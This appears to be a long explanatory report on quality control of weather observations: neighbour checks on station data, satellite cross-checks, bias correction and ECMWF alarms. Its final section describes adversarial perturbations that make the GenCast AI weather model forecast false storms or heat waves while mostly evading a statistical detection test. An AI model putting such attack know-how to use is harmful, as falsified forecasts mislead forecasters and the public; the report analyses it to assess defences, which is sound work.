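The score depends on how accurately the neighbours predict the station's reading. Suppose a reading is 5 °C above the prediction, and the reading and the prediction each have an error variance of 0.5. The score is 5²/(0.5 + 0.5) = 25. Where stations are sparse, the prediction is less certain. If its error variance is 4.5, the same 5 °C difference gives a score of only 5²/(0.5 + 4.5) = 5.

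MET Norway accepts scores of up to 12 from official stations that meet WMO standards. For other stations, the limit is 4 if the reading is too warm and 8 if it is too cold, because private thermometers in the sun or near a wall often read too high. In the sparse case above, the test would accept the 5 °C error from an official station but flag it from a private one. The test therefore tolerates larger errors from official stations, even though the documented tampering cases all involved official networks.

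Uboldi, Oberto and colleagues report in *Automatic quality control* that Italy uses a rewritten version of the test every month to prepare data for judging forecasts. MET Norway has since turned TITAN into *Titanlib*, a set of functions that other services can build into their own systems.

### Privately owned stations

Netatmo, a company that sells home weather stations, passes the stations' readings to MET Norway. In August 2020 Belgium had 4,003 Netatmo stations and 29 official stations that met WMO standards, according to *CS-MASK* (Caluwaerts, Termonia and Vergauwen, 2026). *Quality Control Tools for Observations from Personal Weather Stations* (Medeiros, 2023) reports that private stations across Europe deliver millions of data entries a minute.

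The readings are useful despite their quality. *Private Observations Improve MET Norway's Operational Weather Forecasts* (Nipen, Seierstad and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding them to MET Norway's short-range temperature forecasts halved the frequency of errors above 3 °C and reduced the average error by 30 percent. These stations also give every official station more neighbours, which strengthens buddy checks of official data.

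TITAN removes 21 percent of temperature measurements on average, most of them through the spatial consistency test, which flags about 16 percent of the data. At noon on 28 July 2019, when Oslo was at about 30 °C, roughly ten stations reported more than 40 °C and failed a simple limit check. Most of the other flagged readings failed the spatial consistency test.

A removed reading isn't necessarily wrong. Båserud and colleagues believe that the great majority of private readings represent the real weather, but they would rather lose good data than keep bad data. De Baar and van der Schrier (2024), in *Come as you are*, estimated air temperatures in the Netherlands for 1,704 times in 2023 and found that this caution can make estimates worse. Well-tuned quality control removed 85 percent of the private data, and temperature maps made from the rest were significantly worse than maps made from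 all of it. When they instead used the nearest station's value as the estimate, quality control helped by some measures. A map combines many stations, so random errors partly cancel, whereas a single station's error fully affects the estimate.

A buddy check can also reject a few good stations in unusual places because thousands of cheaper ones outnumber them. Caluwaerts and colleagues therefore check Belgium's official stations first, then other professional networks, and private stations last. Observations that pass one round serve as references in the next, and later rounds cannot reject them.

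The software also rechecks readings that fail against their nearest neighbours, because a station in a dense city centre can differ from one in a park 2 km away while both are correct. It compares the failed reading with more distant stations that have the same type of land cover, and keeps the reading if it agrees with them. The researchers report that this substantially reduced false rejections.

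*An operational framework to automatically evaluate the quality of weather observations* (2022) describes Australia's approach, which compares stations outside the official network only with official ones. It needs at least two official stations within 200 km. A further test compares a station's change since the previous day with the change at official stations, so a thermometer that always reads a degree too warm can pass, while a sudden jump stands out.

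### How many errors the checks catch

The best way to measure detection is to insert known errors into good data. Båserud and Lussana (2021) did this in *A spatial consistency test for the quality control of meteorological observations*, using 17 high-quality Norwegian stations in February 2020, a month in which the official quality control had found no errors there. Each hour they changed the temperature at about two of the stations by 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 or 5 °C, up or down, and ran the test with all the surrounding stations, including private ones. They repeated the experiment four times. This newer version of the test calculates its score differently, and they tried score limits of 2, 3, 4 and 6.

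With the strictest limit, the test caught almost every error of 5 °C. With any limit, it caught almost no errors of 0.1 or 0.5 °C, partly because its settings deliberately allow disagreements of up to 1 °C when the surrounding stations also fit their predictions. The share of 2 and 3 °C errors it caught depended strongly on the limit. The strictest limit wrongly flagged 3 percent of good readings, and the others less than 1 percent. For these 17 stations, 3 percent would mean about 12 false alarms a day.

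Detection was better at city stations with many neighbours than at three remote ones in the mountains, on an island and in the far north. The city stations had false alarms only at the strictest limit, while the remote stations also had some at limits of 3 and 4. The February results may also be better than those for other months. Early results for June showed a larger difference between errors that were too warm and too cold, which the researchers suspect comes from sunlight on private thermometers.

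The results for real errors were less clear. In 2020, MET Norway's official quality control corrected 75 temperature readings at these stations, and the spatial consistency test caught about 50 of them. The 75 included values such as −99.9 °C, which stood for missing data and which any limit check would find, and corrections of only 0.1 to 0.3 °C, which hardly matter to a forecast. The two-thirds detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the test catches errors of a few degrees.

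In a companion report, Lussana and Båserud (2021) simulated temperatures at 395 real station locations around Folldal, a Norwegian mountain valley, and replaced up to half of the values with random ones. The test was still useful when half the values were random, but only within a narrow range of limits. When they inserted no errors, limits below 1.5 wrongly flagged 30 to 75 percent of readings in some settings, and limits of 3 or more flagged none. The random values were independent, so the false readings rarely matched one another.

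The test performs poorly on rain. On real Norwegian data from 2020, misses far outnumbered hits, and a score on which chance performance earns zero stayed close to zero whatever the limit. Rain can fall on one gauge and not on the next, so a dry gauge near wet ones is weak evidence of a fault. Comparing gauges with radar helps more. During a thunderstorm over Oslo in August 2019, rainfall varied from 0 to 42 mm within a few kilometres. TITAN's ordinary buddy check flagged one gauge, and the radar comparison flagged all the others, though some of their readings were probably correct.

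Operational checks also miss accidental errors. *Mesonet Wind Quality Monitoring Allowing Assimilation in the RUC* (Benjamin, Moninger and colleagues, 2007) reports that faulty observations from aircraft, balloons and surface stations passed the existing US checks in 2006 and 2007 and caused problems in the operational models.

### Machine-learning versions

MET Norway is now training a neural network to do the prediction step. *Deep Neural Networks for the reconstruction of near-surface hourly temperature* (Carrer, Miglio and Lussana, 2025) presents a version that takes in the temperatures, positions and heights of the 15 nearest stations, along with the time and the position of the station being tested. It outputs a probability distribution for that station's temperature, so the service could flag a reading in the distribution's tails.

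Private stations supply the training data. *Deep Neural Networks for the reconstruction of near-surface hourly temperature* (Lussana, Carrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that used 20 neighbours and 145 to 180 million examples for each calendar month. Carrer and colleagues report that one of the largest deviations was a reading of 27.9 °C where the network predicted 23.9 °C. They consider the temperature predictions useful for quality control, but think that rain needs additional information, such as a reanalysis. The work is preliminary, and MET Norway still has to choose the limits for flagging a reading, so there are no detection rates to compare with the older test.

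Machine learning has also been used to detect a single type of fault, a weather vane that sticks in light wind and keeps reporting an old direction. *Advancing Data Quality Assurance with Machine Learning* (de Feiter, Strickland and Garcia-Marti, 2025) reports that this happened 4.5 percent of the time over 20 years, and that the best methods tested identified it with about 75 percent accuracy.

Quality control for some large new data sets relies more on a weather model than on neighbouring stations. *Vernier* (2026), a project on very detailed surface weather, uses 59,535 stations in and around the United States, most of them from volunteer and regional networks. Its filter for gross errors compares each reading with the analysis of a US forecast model. Its quality control removes little data other than wind readings.

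### Where neighbours are a poor guide

A buddy check only works if a station has enough neighbours. *HadISD* (2012), a global archive of station records, skips its neighbour check where a station has fewer than three valid neighbours. Båserud and Lussana had to leave out two Norwegian stations, Vardø and Svalbard airport, because they had too few neighbours. TITAN marks private stations as isolated if they have fewer than five neighbours within 15 km and 200 metres of height, and lets the user decide what to do with them. Official stations are exempt, so a forecast can use a remote official station's readings even when there is no neighbour to check them against.

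Machine learning models have the same difficulty. *How many stations are sufficient?* (2025) tested how well models predict temperature and humidity at city stations using data from fewer and fewer other stations. Temperature errors above 8 °C were rare, and all occurred at the edges of the study area, where a station has neighbours on only one side.

The assumption that temperature falls with height can fail in mountains. Cold air sinks into valleys on calm winter nights, and Carrer and colleagues describe a valley where the temperature rose by 10 °C within 200 metres of height, when the standard adjustment would have predicted a fall of 1.3 °C. In the valley around Lillehammer on a November morning in 2019, the spatial consistency test flagged several readings even though none was far from the rest. In Lussana and Båserud's simulations, the test also performed worse when the valley's temperatures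 differed more from the surrounding region's.

Coasts have sharp contrasts too. On 5 August 2020, a sea breeze moved inland across Belgium, with cool air behind its edge and warm air ahead, so stations on either side could disagree even if both were working properly. Even on flat ground, two stations can differ for no obvious reason. *BRUCE (Bayesian Rio Urban Climate Estimator)* (2026) reports that the median daily temperatures at an official and a private station 248 metres apart in Rio de Janeiro differed by about 1.2 °C over 83 days, although their daily maximums agreed. A limit tight enough to catch a false change of 1 °C would have flagged one of them on many days.

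Real extremes are hardest to judge when they cover a small area. If a thunderstorm passes over only one station, that station's reading is correct, but its neighbours' readings can't confirm it. HadISD's documentation describes its neighbour check as less powerful for local storms. Neighbours are more useful when an event reaches several stations. In one case from WeatherReal, a sudden change in pressure looked like an error at a single station, but all eight neighbours showed the same pattern, so the reading was kept.

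That reasoning depends on neighbouring stations having independent errors. WeatherReal assumes that equipment and transmission faults are unlikely to affect several stations at once. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) tested this assumption by simulating blocked rain gauges in Oklahoma and Africa. Dust or a sandstorm can block several gauges in the same area there. Four existing methods worked well when the blocked gauges were scattered, but poorly when they formed large clusters. Two new methods, which assess all the gauges in a network together, did better on the clusters.

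## How are satellite data cross-checked?

Neighbouring measurements from one satellite come from the same instrument and share its errors, so a buddy check among them would not detect those errors. A badly calibrated satellite also produces errors around the globe. McNally, Auligné and colleagues (2006) warn in *A variational approach to satellite bias correction* that an uncorrected satellite bias can damage forecasts worldwide very quickly. Forecasting centres therefore use satellite cross-validation, which compares each satellite's measurements with those from other satellites, with balloons and other trusted measurements, and with the background.

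### From radiation to a departure

Satellites measure air temperature indirectly. Their instruments measure radiance, the strength of the radiation arriving from below, in narrow frequency bands called channels. Centres usually express it as a brightness temperature, the temperature of a perfect emitter that would give off the same radiation. A brightness temperature isn't the air temperature at any one height, because the radiation comes from a deep layer of air.

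Different satellite channels cover different layers of the atmosphere. Oxygen, for example, emits and absorbs microwaves between 50 and 60 GHz. At frequencies where it absorbs strongly, radiation from the lower atmosphere never reaches space, so the satellite receives mainly radiation from high up. More of the radiation comes from lower down at frequencies where oxygen absorbs weakly.

ECMWF calculates the radiance a satellite would measure if the background were correct, then compares it with the measured radiance. It does this because working backwards from radiance to temperature is hard, as many different atmospheres could produce the same radiance. *Arctic Weather Satellite assessment and assimilation at ECMWF* (Duncan, Bormann and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a small European satellite with 19 microwave channels. A radiative transfer model uses the background at the place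 and time of the measurement to calculate how much radiation the air, clouds, rain and ground would send towards the satellite in each channel. The departure is the measured brightness temperature minus the calculated one. ECMWF makes this comparison for hundreds of millions of radiances a day.

In clear skies, the background's error in these microwave channels is about 0.1 to 1 K, and is about ten times smaller in temperature channels than in humidity channels. ECMWF averages neighbouring measurements from this satellite, about 30 at a time in the middle of its track. If each measurement had an independent random error of 0.6 K, the average would have an error of 0.11 K. A bias of a few tenths of a kelvin can therefore stand out in a temperature channel.

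But a persistent departure doesn't show where the error is. McNally and colleagues list the instrument, the radiative transfer calculation and the background as possible sources, and errors from these often occur together. The comparisons below help to separate them.

### Two satellites over the same place

The most direct check compares measurements from two satellites without using a forecast model. In a simultaneous nadir overpass (SNO), two satellites observe the same place from directly overhead at nearly the same time, as Iacovazzi (2008) explains in *Inter-Calibration of Low-Earth-Orbit Satellite Instruments Using the SNO Method*. If one measures 250.4 K and the other 250.1 K in equivalent channels, the difference comes mainly from the instruments, because the air below is the same.

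WMO and the satellite agencies set up the Global Space-based Inter-Calibration System (GSICS) in 2005 to organise such comparisons. According to GSICS's *Objectives*, it develops common methods, compares satellites with reference instruments and checks their measurements against reference sites on the ground. The resulting corrections can be large. An infrared channel on the American satellite GOES-12 differed by 3 K from values calculated from a US analysis, and GSICS's *Global Space-based Inter-Calibration System Products* reports that a correction brought the difference close to zero.

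Polar-orbiting satellites in different orbits observe the same place at the same time mostly at high latitudes, so comparing their measurements reveals little about errors over warm tropical seas. Some pairs, such as Suomi NPP and NOAA-20, hardly ever coincide at all. These two carry the same type of imager but follow the same orbit about half a revolution apart. Chang and Xiong, in *SNPP and N20 VIIRS thermal emissive bands calibration comparison*, therefore compared each of them with a geostationary satellite and subtracted one result from the other.

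### The double difference

A forecast model can serve as the link instead, which allows centres to compare satellites that pass hours apart:

double difference = departure of satellite A − departure of satellite B

Suppose satellite A measures 251.2 K where the background predicts 250.5 K, a departure of +0.7 K. Later, satellite B measures 247.6 K in the same channel where the background predicts 247.1 K, a departure of +0.5 K. Subtracting B's departure from A's gives a double difference of 0.2 K. If the background was 0.5 K too cold both times, A reads 0.2 K too warm and B is accurate. If the background was 0.4 K too cold both times, A reads 0.3 K too warm and B reads 0.1 K too warm. In both cases, the satellites' errors differ by 0.2 K, because the background's error cancels in the subtraction.

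Centres do this with averages of many departures, since a single pair would contain too much random error. The background error also cancels only if its average is the same for both satellites. If the model is too cold in the morning and accurate in the afternoon, two perfect satellites will appear to disagree when one passes in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

*Observational bias correction in data assimilation*, a training lecture by Bormann, Hersbach and Dee (2023), describes an infrared channel on the NOAA-14 satellite that read 2.0 K warmer than the background. The channel is sensitive to air about 4 km up. The same channel on NOAA-16 had no bias, so the double difference was 2.0 K. That alone could not show which satellite was wrong, but other similar measurements also agreed with the background, which suggested that the error was in NOAA-14. ECMWF's 2024 version of the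 lecture adds that the problem was related to the channel's spectral response, meaning how strongly it responds to each frequency.

Centres can also compare one instrument with two models. In another case from the lecture, a channel's bias changed similarly in two forecasting systems and seemed to follow the instrument's temperature. Two models were unlikely to develop the same error at the same time, so the instrument was the more likely cause.

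These comparisons are strongest when only one satellite is wrong, as Imgrund and colleagues assume in their experiment with an AI weather model. If several satellites have the same error, their double differences are zero. Agreement between satellites is therefore weaker evidence when they share a design, a calibration method or a processing centre.

### Balloons and radio occultation

When two sources disagree, an independent kind of measurement helps show which is wrong. Researchers sometimes fly instruments on aircraft or launch balloons as a satellite passes overhead. These measurements are very accurate but cover only a few places and times. For everyday checks, centres rely on routine balloon launches and on radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites.

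Weather balloons and radio occultation both have limits as checks on other satellite data. Sunlight warms a balloon's thermometer, so forecasting centres correct balloon temperatures before assimilation, and most balloons are launched over land. Radio occultation covers the globe well and has small biases, but it is most useful for temperature in the upper troposphere and the stratosphere, which starts roughly 10 to 15 km up.

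In the late 1990s, such comparisons revealed an error in ECMWF's forecast model, although ECMWF usually assumed that the satellite was at fault. Measurements from a new microwave instrument, AMSU-A, disagreed with the model background high in the stratosphere. Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* reports that the differences varied with the seasons by about 3 K on average, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This pattern strongly suggested a model error, and independent research data confirmed it.

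ECMWF's correction method at the time was meant to remove every systematic difference between the satellite data and the model, so it would have adjusted accurate measurements to fit a wrong forecast. The centre instead made what McNally and colleagues call a "rather courageous decision" to start using AMSU-A's highest channel without correction.

### Variational bias correction

By 2006 ECMWF was using about 30 satellite instruments with more than 500 channels, each of which might need its own correction. Staff could no longer manage this by hand. They had already stopped and restarted production of an earlier reanalysis, ERA-40, many times to retune its corrections. In 2006 ECMWF introduced variational bias correction, which estimates the corrections inside 4D-Var at the same time as the weather. The US national centre had used the idea since the 1990s.

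Each channel has a short formula for its bias:

bias = β₀ + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + …

The p values are known quantities, such as the thickness of a layer of air. The first coefficient, β₀, is a constant offset, and 4D-Var updates the β coefficients in every 12-hour cycle. Centres use only a few terms because a formula with too many could absorb real differences between the weather and the forecast.

In the simplest case, a channel has only a constant offset β and responds directly to a single temperature T. The system then looks for the values of T and β that make this sum smallest:

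(T − background)²/σ_b² + (β − previous β)²/σ_β² + (observation − β − T)²/σ_o²

As before, σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the background and the observation. The new value, σ_β, controls how quickly the correction can change. A balloon reading adds a term, (balloon − T)²/σ_balloon². The balloon is called an anchor observation because this term contains no β, so changing the correction cannot account for a disagreement with the balloon.

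Suppose the satellite reads 251 K, the background is 250 K, and β starts at zero and can change freely. Without a balloon reading, the sum is smallest when β accounts for the whole 1 K difference and T stays at 250 K. The satellite reading therefore has no effect on the estimated temperature, whether it was right or wrong. If a balloon also reads 250 K, the result is the same, but independent evidence supports it.

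If the balloon reads 251 K and is as reliable as the background, T rises to 250.5 K and the correction β is only 0.5 K. If the model keeps the warmer temperature, T rises to 250.75 K in the next cycle and β falls to 0.25 K. The unnecessary correction halves with each cycle.

ECMWF saw something similar when it tested the method on data from the summer of 2005. Balloon data showed that the background was too cold in the lower stratosphere of the Northern Hemisphere. The satellite data appeared to agree with the background only because of their old corrections. Over several weeks, the new method reduced those corrections and the analysis warmed.

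Auligné, McNally and Dee (2007), in *Adaptive bias correction for satellite data in a numerical weather prediction system*, compared variational bias correction with two alternatives, one that kept its corrections fixed and another that updated them separately from the analysis. In simulations, they shifted either the observations or the background and looked at how each method responded. They judged the variational method a good compromise, with some skill at distinguishing observation errors from background errors when unbiased observations were available.

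That condition makes the location of anchors important. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) examined when anchors work, using equations and a simplified 40-variable atmosphere. Anchors worked best when they were precise and measured the same quantities as the satellite. They also had to be where the model's bias was similar to its bias at the satellite's measurements. A balloon over Europe does little to correct for a model error that occurs only over the Southern Ocean. The researchers concluded that satellite corrections may be more vulnerable to model error in regions with few anchors. Radio occultation soundings are anchors, so jamming that removes them over Eastern Europe leaves fewer anchors there.

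ECMWF (2020) still used AMSU-A's highest channel as an uncorrected anchor at altitudes above the reach of balloons and most useful radio occultation data. It assumed that the channel's bias was smaller than the model's, but this ignored differences between individual satellites. By 2023 the centre was correcting the channel again, with an extra penalty on large corrections.

### When the model changes and the satellite does not

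The correction method uses the difference between satellite and model, so without anchors it can't distinguish a change in one from a change in the other. Suppose the true temperature and the satellite's reading both stay at 250 K, while the model starts there and becomes 0.1 K colder in every cycle. If no anchor counters the drift and the correction can change freely, it grows by 0.1 K each cycle. After ten cycles, or five days, the model is at 249 K and the system subtracts 1 K from an accurate satellite reading. The difference between the corrected reading and the model stays at zero throughout, so it gives no sign of a problem.

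McNally and colleagues report that, in simulations, a completely unconstrained correction eventually makes the analysis follow the model's own climate. Their tests with the full ECMWF system showed only a very small, slow drift, perhaps because balloon data and the short formulas still limited it. The later training lecture shows an unrealistic drift in corrections high in the stratosphere, where ECMWF had no good anchors.

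Quality control can also make the correction drift. Clouds make some infrared readings too cold, and the background check removes most of these. The few that pass lower the average departure, and the correction shifts to compensate. This changes which readings pass the next check, so the correction and the set of accepted data can gradually drift together. The automatic correction of the Antarctic pressure station failed in much the same way.

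A wrong correction can damage a long record. Dee describes a jump of about 1 K between the background and balloon temperatures during 1975 and most of 1976, which researchers traced to an erroneous correction of data from the NOAA-4 satellite. He recommends caution when the source of a bias is unknown, since attributing it to the wrong source forces the analysis to agree with the biased one. Making no correction may be safest when the source is unknown.

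Sudden changes in an instrument are easier to handle. On 1 November 1986, the calibration of a microwave channel on the NOAA-9 satellite changed abruptly, possibly because of a solar flare. When ECMWF later reran this period with variational correction, quality control at first rejected almost all of the channel's data. The correction began adjusting to the few readings that passed, which let more through. Within a few days the system was using the whole channel again, and the fit to balloon temperatures had hardly changed.

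The correction helps protect against a constant offset, whatever its cause. But once it has adjusted for the offset, the departures look normal again. A monitoring system has to track the size of the correction as well as the departures, or it will miss the offset.

Real instruments can also drift slowly. Ice on a sensor of the European satellite Meteosat-9 gradually changed the response of one infrared channel until operators removed the ice by heating. Other errors vary within each orbit and may not fit a simple formula. *Orbital biases in AMSU-A and ATMS observations in the ECMWF system* found such errors of up to 0.1 to 0.2 K in two types of microwave instrument. They were largest from June to October and caused systematic daily changes in the analysis. Errors this small can therefore matter even though they are no larger than the instruments' random noise.

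### Which comparisons come before the forecast

Before assimilation, the system applies the data provider's quality flags, the limits and background checks described earlier, and tests for radio interference. The interference tests wrongly flag at most 0.2 percent of apparently clean data, according to *Assessing RFI flags at passive microwave bands with an NWP model*. Variational bias correction runs during assimilation, so it can also change the resulting forecast.

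Overpass comparisons and double differences come later, because they need statistics from many measurements. ECMWF's automatic alarms also run after assimilation. *Data alerts*, from the European satellite-data programme NWP SAF, says they run twice a day for the main analysis and four times a day for a faster version. A fault that passes the earlier checks has therefore entered at least one analysis before the alarm goes off.

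### How the alarms work

For each satellite channel, ECMWF's alarms track the number of observations, the average departure, the scatter of the departures and the bias correction. In the 2014 version described by Dahoui and colleagues, the system calculated the normal range of each statistic from the past 20 days, leaving out the latest two:

normal range = average ± 5 × standard deviation

Suppose the scatter of a channel's departures averages 0.16 K, with a standard deviation of 0.004 K from one cycle to the next. The normal range, five standard deviations either side of the average, is then 0.14 to 0.18 K. If the scatter rises to 0.21 K, the increase of 0.05 K is far too small to notice in a single reading, but it is 12.5 standard deviations. The system issues a severe warning at ten or more.

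These moving limits detect sudden changes but adapt to lasting ones. To catch slow drifts in satellite data, the system has a second set of limits that don't follow the latest data. Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues (2020), in *Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations*, report that the system recalculates this second set every three months and staff do so on demand. By then ECMWF had shortened the period for the moving limits to ten days. Ground stations had only moving limits, although ECMWF planned to add fixed ones for whole regions.

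The alarms also have to distinguish faults from unusual weather. If a channel looks wrong worldwide, the instrument is probably at fault, but if it looks wrong in only one region, the problem may be in the model. The system also checks whether other instruments show the same pattern and whether ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations shows unusually high uncertainty there.

The shock wave from the eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai on 15 January 2022 increased the scatter of departures on several satellites at once. Dahoui (2023), in *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies*, reports that a new version of the system correctly attributed the resulting warnings to something other than bad data, mainly because many independent sources showed the same event.

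The new version uses neural networks to model how each statistic normally behaves. One network is trained on the past three months to find sudden changes, and another on the past year to find slow drifts. A second kind of model then rates the severity of each warning and identifies its probable cause. This model was trained mostly on past warnings that ECMWF had labelled semi-automatically, so it largely reproduces the rules behind those labels.

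ECMWF planned to introduce this version in 2023. Dahoui also described later plans to check data before assimilation and to train the system on simulated hacking and data tampering. The second plan matters because a system trained only on ordinary faults has no examples of deliberate ones.

### Faults caught and missed

On 19 April 2013 the Moon entered the view of empty space that the American microwave instrument ATMS uses to calibrate itself. The instrument included the Moon's radiation in its cold reference, which made its measurements wrong along parts of some orbits. ECMWF's system issued severe warnings for several channels that day. The data provider's flags had missed some of the contaminated data because the method for detecting the Moon was still being developed.

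ECMWF's log for 2025 and its log for 2026| record more recent cases.

| Data | Problem | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| CrIS, an infrared instrument on NOAA-21 | quality fell; emergency block | 3 to 26 March 2025 |
| Wave heights from Sentinel-3A | severe anomaly for about six orbits | 10 May 2025 |
| AIRS, an infrared instrument | more noise in a channel used to find clouds | blocked 23 June to 10 July 2025 |
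| Arctic Weather Satellite | unexpected shift in bias | blocked 23 October to 3 November 2025 |
| AMSR2, a microwave instrument | wrong viewing angle after an undocumented change | February 2023 to 22 July 2025 |
| AMSU-A on Metop-C, one channel | increasing noise | excluded from 15 January 2026 |

The logs don't record how large these errors were or whether an alarm, a person or the data provider noticed them first. The AMSR2 case is the most worrying, because the wrong angle remained for more than two years. EUMETSAT had changed the data without documenting it, so a legitimate processing centre introduced the error.

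ECMWF's 2025 log also lists a cybersecurity incident at South Africa's regional telecommunication hub, which interrupted station and balloon reports from 26 January to 15 February. An outage like this is easy to detect because the alarms count incoming observations. The entry contains no mention of altered data.

Dahoui and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the alarms detected almost all severe problems, with very few severe false alarms, but they had not verified this objectively. They compared the alarms with daily monitoring and outside reports, so a problem that nobody had noticed could not count as a miss.

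People still have to interpret the warnings, and there can be many. In 2014 the system took no action itself, and staff used its results to update the blocklist. For the 12:00 UTC cycle on 3 April 2026, a status page created by Dahoui listed only three warnings for satellites but dozens of persistent severe ones for individual ground stations. Many concerned humidity in South and Southeast Asia, where errors in the model could explain so many simultaneous warnings as easily as errors at the stations.

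Staff also find errors that have already affected an analysis. On 27 April 2022, data from an Indian weather balloon had the wrong position and changed the analysis of winds over the Indian Ocean. Analysts found the error during their daily review, according to ECMWF's *How to monitor observations to ensure the best possible forecasts*. The centre recorded more than 40 significant data events that year.

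Other organisations also check data from the same satellites. NOAA's *STAR Integrated Calibration/Validation System* publishes daily maps of the difference between satellite channel measurements and values calculated from ECMWF's model. This gives a second group a chance to notice a fault, but an error in ECMWF's model would appear in both ECMWF's and NOAA's comparisons.

### Checking ground stations with radar and satellites

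Remote measurements can also expose a bad ground station, even one with no others nearby. Weather radar measures the echoes of pulses reflected by raindrops, so it can show rain falling over a gauge that reads zero. This kind of evidence was needed in the Colorado and Kansas cases.

Radar is better at finding a blocked rain gauge than one that reads slightly low, because it measures drops in the air, which can evaporate or drift sideways before they reach the ground. The same echo can also come from different amounts of rain. ECMWF applies variational bias correction to the radar rainfall it uses, so it doesn't treat radar as a perfect reference.

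Satellite images can also reveal errors in ground reports of snow. In mid-October 2021, ECMWF's analysis contained snow that didn't exist, because cut hay had been recorded as snow in some ground reports. ECMWF removed those reports after satellite images of the area showed they were wrong, but by then the false snow was already in the analysis.

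## How far can altered inputs change an AI weather forecast?

Someone who knows an AI weather model in full detail can compute tiny changes to its starting data that make it forecast a false storm or heat wave. Researchers have done this with several models since 2025. They all altered finished grids of weather data on their own computers, so their results are stronger evidence about the models than about whether false observations would pass a forecasting centre's checks.

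### Why tiny changes can add up

Computer scientists call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Its effect depends mainly on its pattern. Suppose the forecast wind over a city depends equally on 5 million input values, and each value changes by one unit. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √5,000,000, or 2,200 units. If every change goes in the direction that strengthens the wind, the total is 5 million units, more than 2,000 times as much.

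Real models are more complicated, because some inputs matter more than others and their effects interact. But the same arithmetic explains how a model can tolerate ordinary measurement errors and still react strongly to smaller errors arranged in a particular pattern.

To find such a pattern, an attacker needs to know how the forecast responds to each input. A computer can calculate this efficiently for most AI models, because developers use the same kind of calculation to train them. Mahendran and colleagues explain in their white paper that training adjusts the model to fit the data, while these attacks adjust the data and leave the model unchanged.

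### The GenCast experiment

Imgrund and colleagues tested GenCast, a Google model that performed best in published comparisons at the time. GenCast takes in two successive states of the global weather, 12 hours apart, and produces the next one by gradually turning random noise into a plausible forecast. It repeats this process to forecast further ahead. Each run differs slightly, so the researchers used the median of five runs.

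The data came from the ERA5 reanalysis for 2022, on a grid with points one degree apart. Each weather state had 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values. The researchers randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Suez and Los Angeles, and a random date for each. For each place, they computed changes to the data from two days before that date, aiming separately for forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain.

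To set the threshold for an "extreme" event, they took the largest deviation from normal at each grid point in every year, found the level that only 1 percent of those yearly maxima exceed, and averaged this level over the globe. An average place would pass it about once in a century. The paper also describes these events as the top 1 percent of measurements, which would be far more common. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) applied the same kind of threshold to rain and found only 219 cases worldwide in the 2022 data.

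The researchers expressed the size of their changes as an increase in noise relative to the background error, and allowed at most 0.25 percent.

| Forecast | Average noise increase needed for a false extreme | Average change in the forecast at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | less than 0.05% | 221 mm |

The change in wind equals 111 km/h averaged over 12 hours, close to the 119 km/h at which a storm becomes a hurricane. Places far from the equator needed somewhat larger changes, but these were still below the limit. Two older attacks that other researchers designed for image generators and robots mostly failed to produce false extremes within the limit, so the result depended on a method adapted to GenCast.

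These figures come from the October 2025 conference paper. Its main results are the same as those in the preprint that Imgrund and colleagues posted in April 2025.

The researchers also tried to hide or move three real events by altering the data two and a half days before each event's peak, using the maximum noise. GenCast had correctly forecast heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in May 2020. With the altered data, the rain disappeared from the target area. The forecast instead showed the storm raining out over the ocean and weakening before landfall, which a forecaster could well have believed.

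The altered forecast for the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing. The researchers targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the predicted heat also disappeared from neighbouring areas, and forecast temperatures around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C. They call these temperatures unnaturally mild and think that aiming for a specific temperature would avoid the problem. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Results from three chosen events can show that such changes are possible, but not how often they would work.

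### How large the changes were

The attack method could change every variable at every grid point, although it is described in the paper's abstract as changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements. The percentages in the table refer to added noise. Changing every value very slightly is a different kind of tampering from changing one value in a thousand by a lot.

The 0.25 percent limit rests on a rough estimate of one satellite's influence. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's analyses, so Imgrund and colleagues assume that an average one accounts for roughly 1 percent of the total observation error. They set the limit at a quarter of that percentage and apply it to the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error. They did not alter one satellite's data and run them through an assimilation system to see how much the analysis would change.

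The noise percentage is also easy to misread. Independent errors add as variances, so changes as large as 7 percent of the background error increase the total noise by only a quarter of a percent:

√(1 + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025

Ueyama and colleagues reran the published attack and give its size as 0.07 in normalised units, which fits this reading. The changes would then be about 28 times as large as "0.25 percent" suggests, but still small. With a background error of 1 °C, a typical change would be 0.07 °C, less than the known errors of 0.1 to 0.2 K in some working microwave instruments. Natural errors of that size don't produce false hurricanes, because they lack the necessary pattern.

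### The detection test

Imgrund and colleagues also examined whether a forecasting centre could notice the changes. They made detection easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the centre knew exactly how large the normal errors in its analysis were, and that the size of those errors never varied. Any added noise then makes the total variance slightly too large, and the centre can use a standard statistical test to look for the excess.

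For each case, the researchers used the smallest change that produced a false extreme. The test detected 3.07 percent of the changes aimed at wind, 2.96 percent of those aimed at temperature and 0.20 percent of those aimed at rain. The two older methods produced larger changes, and the test detected more than 95 percent of them, except for one method's temperature changes, of which it detected 46 percent. The researchers conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

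The evidence supports only a narrower version of that conclusion. The paper doesn't state the test's false-alarm rate, which strongly affects the detection rate. The false-alarm rate must have been 0.2 percent or less, because a test for extra variance detects real extra variance at least as often as it gives a false alarm. A centre willing to accept more false alarms would catch more of the changes.

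In a rough calculation with 5 million independent values, chance alone typically moves the measured variance by about 0.06 percent. If the total noise grows by 0.08 percent, the variance grows by 0.16 percent, about two and a half times the typical chance variation. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would then catch more than half of such changes.

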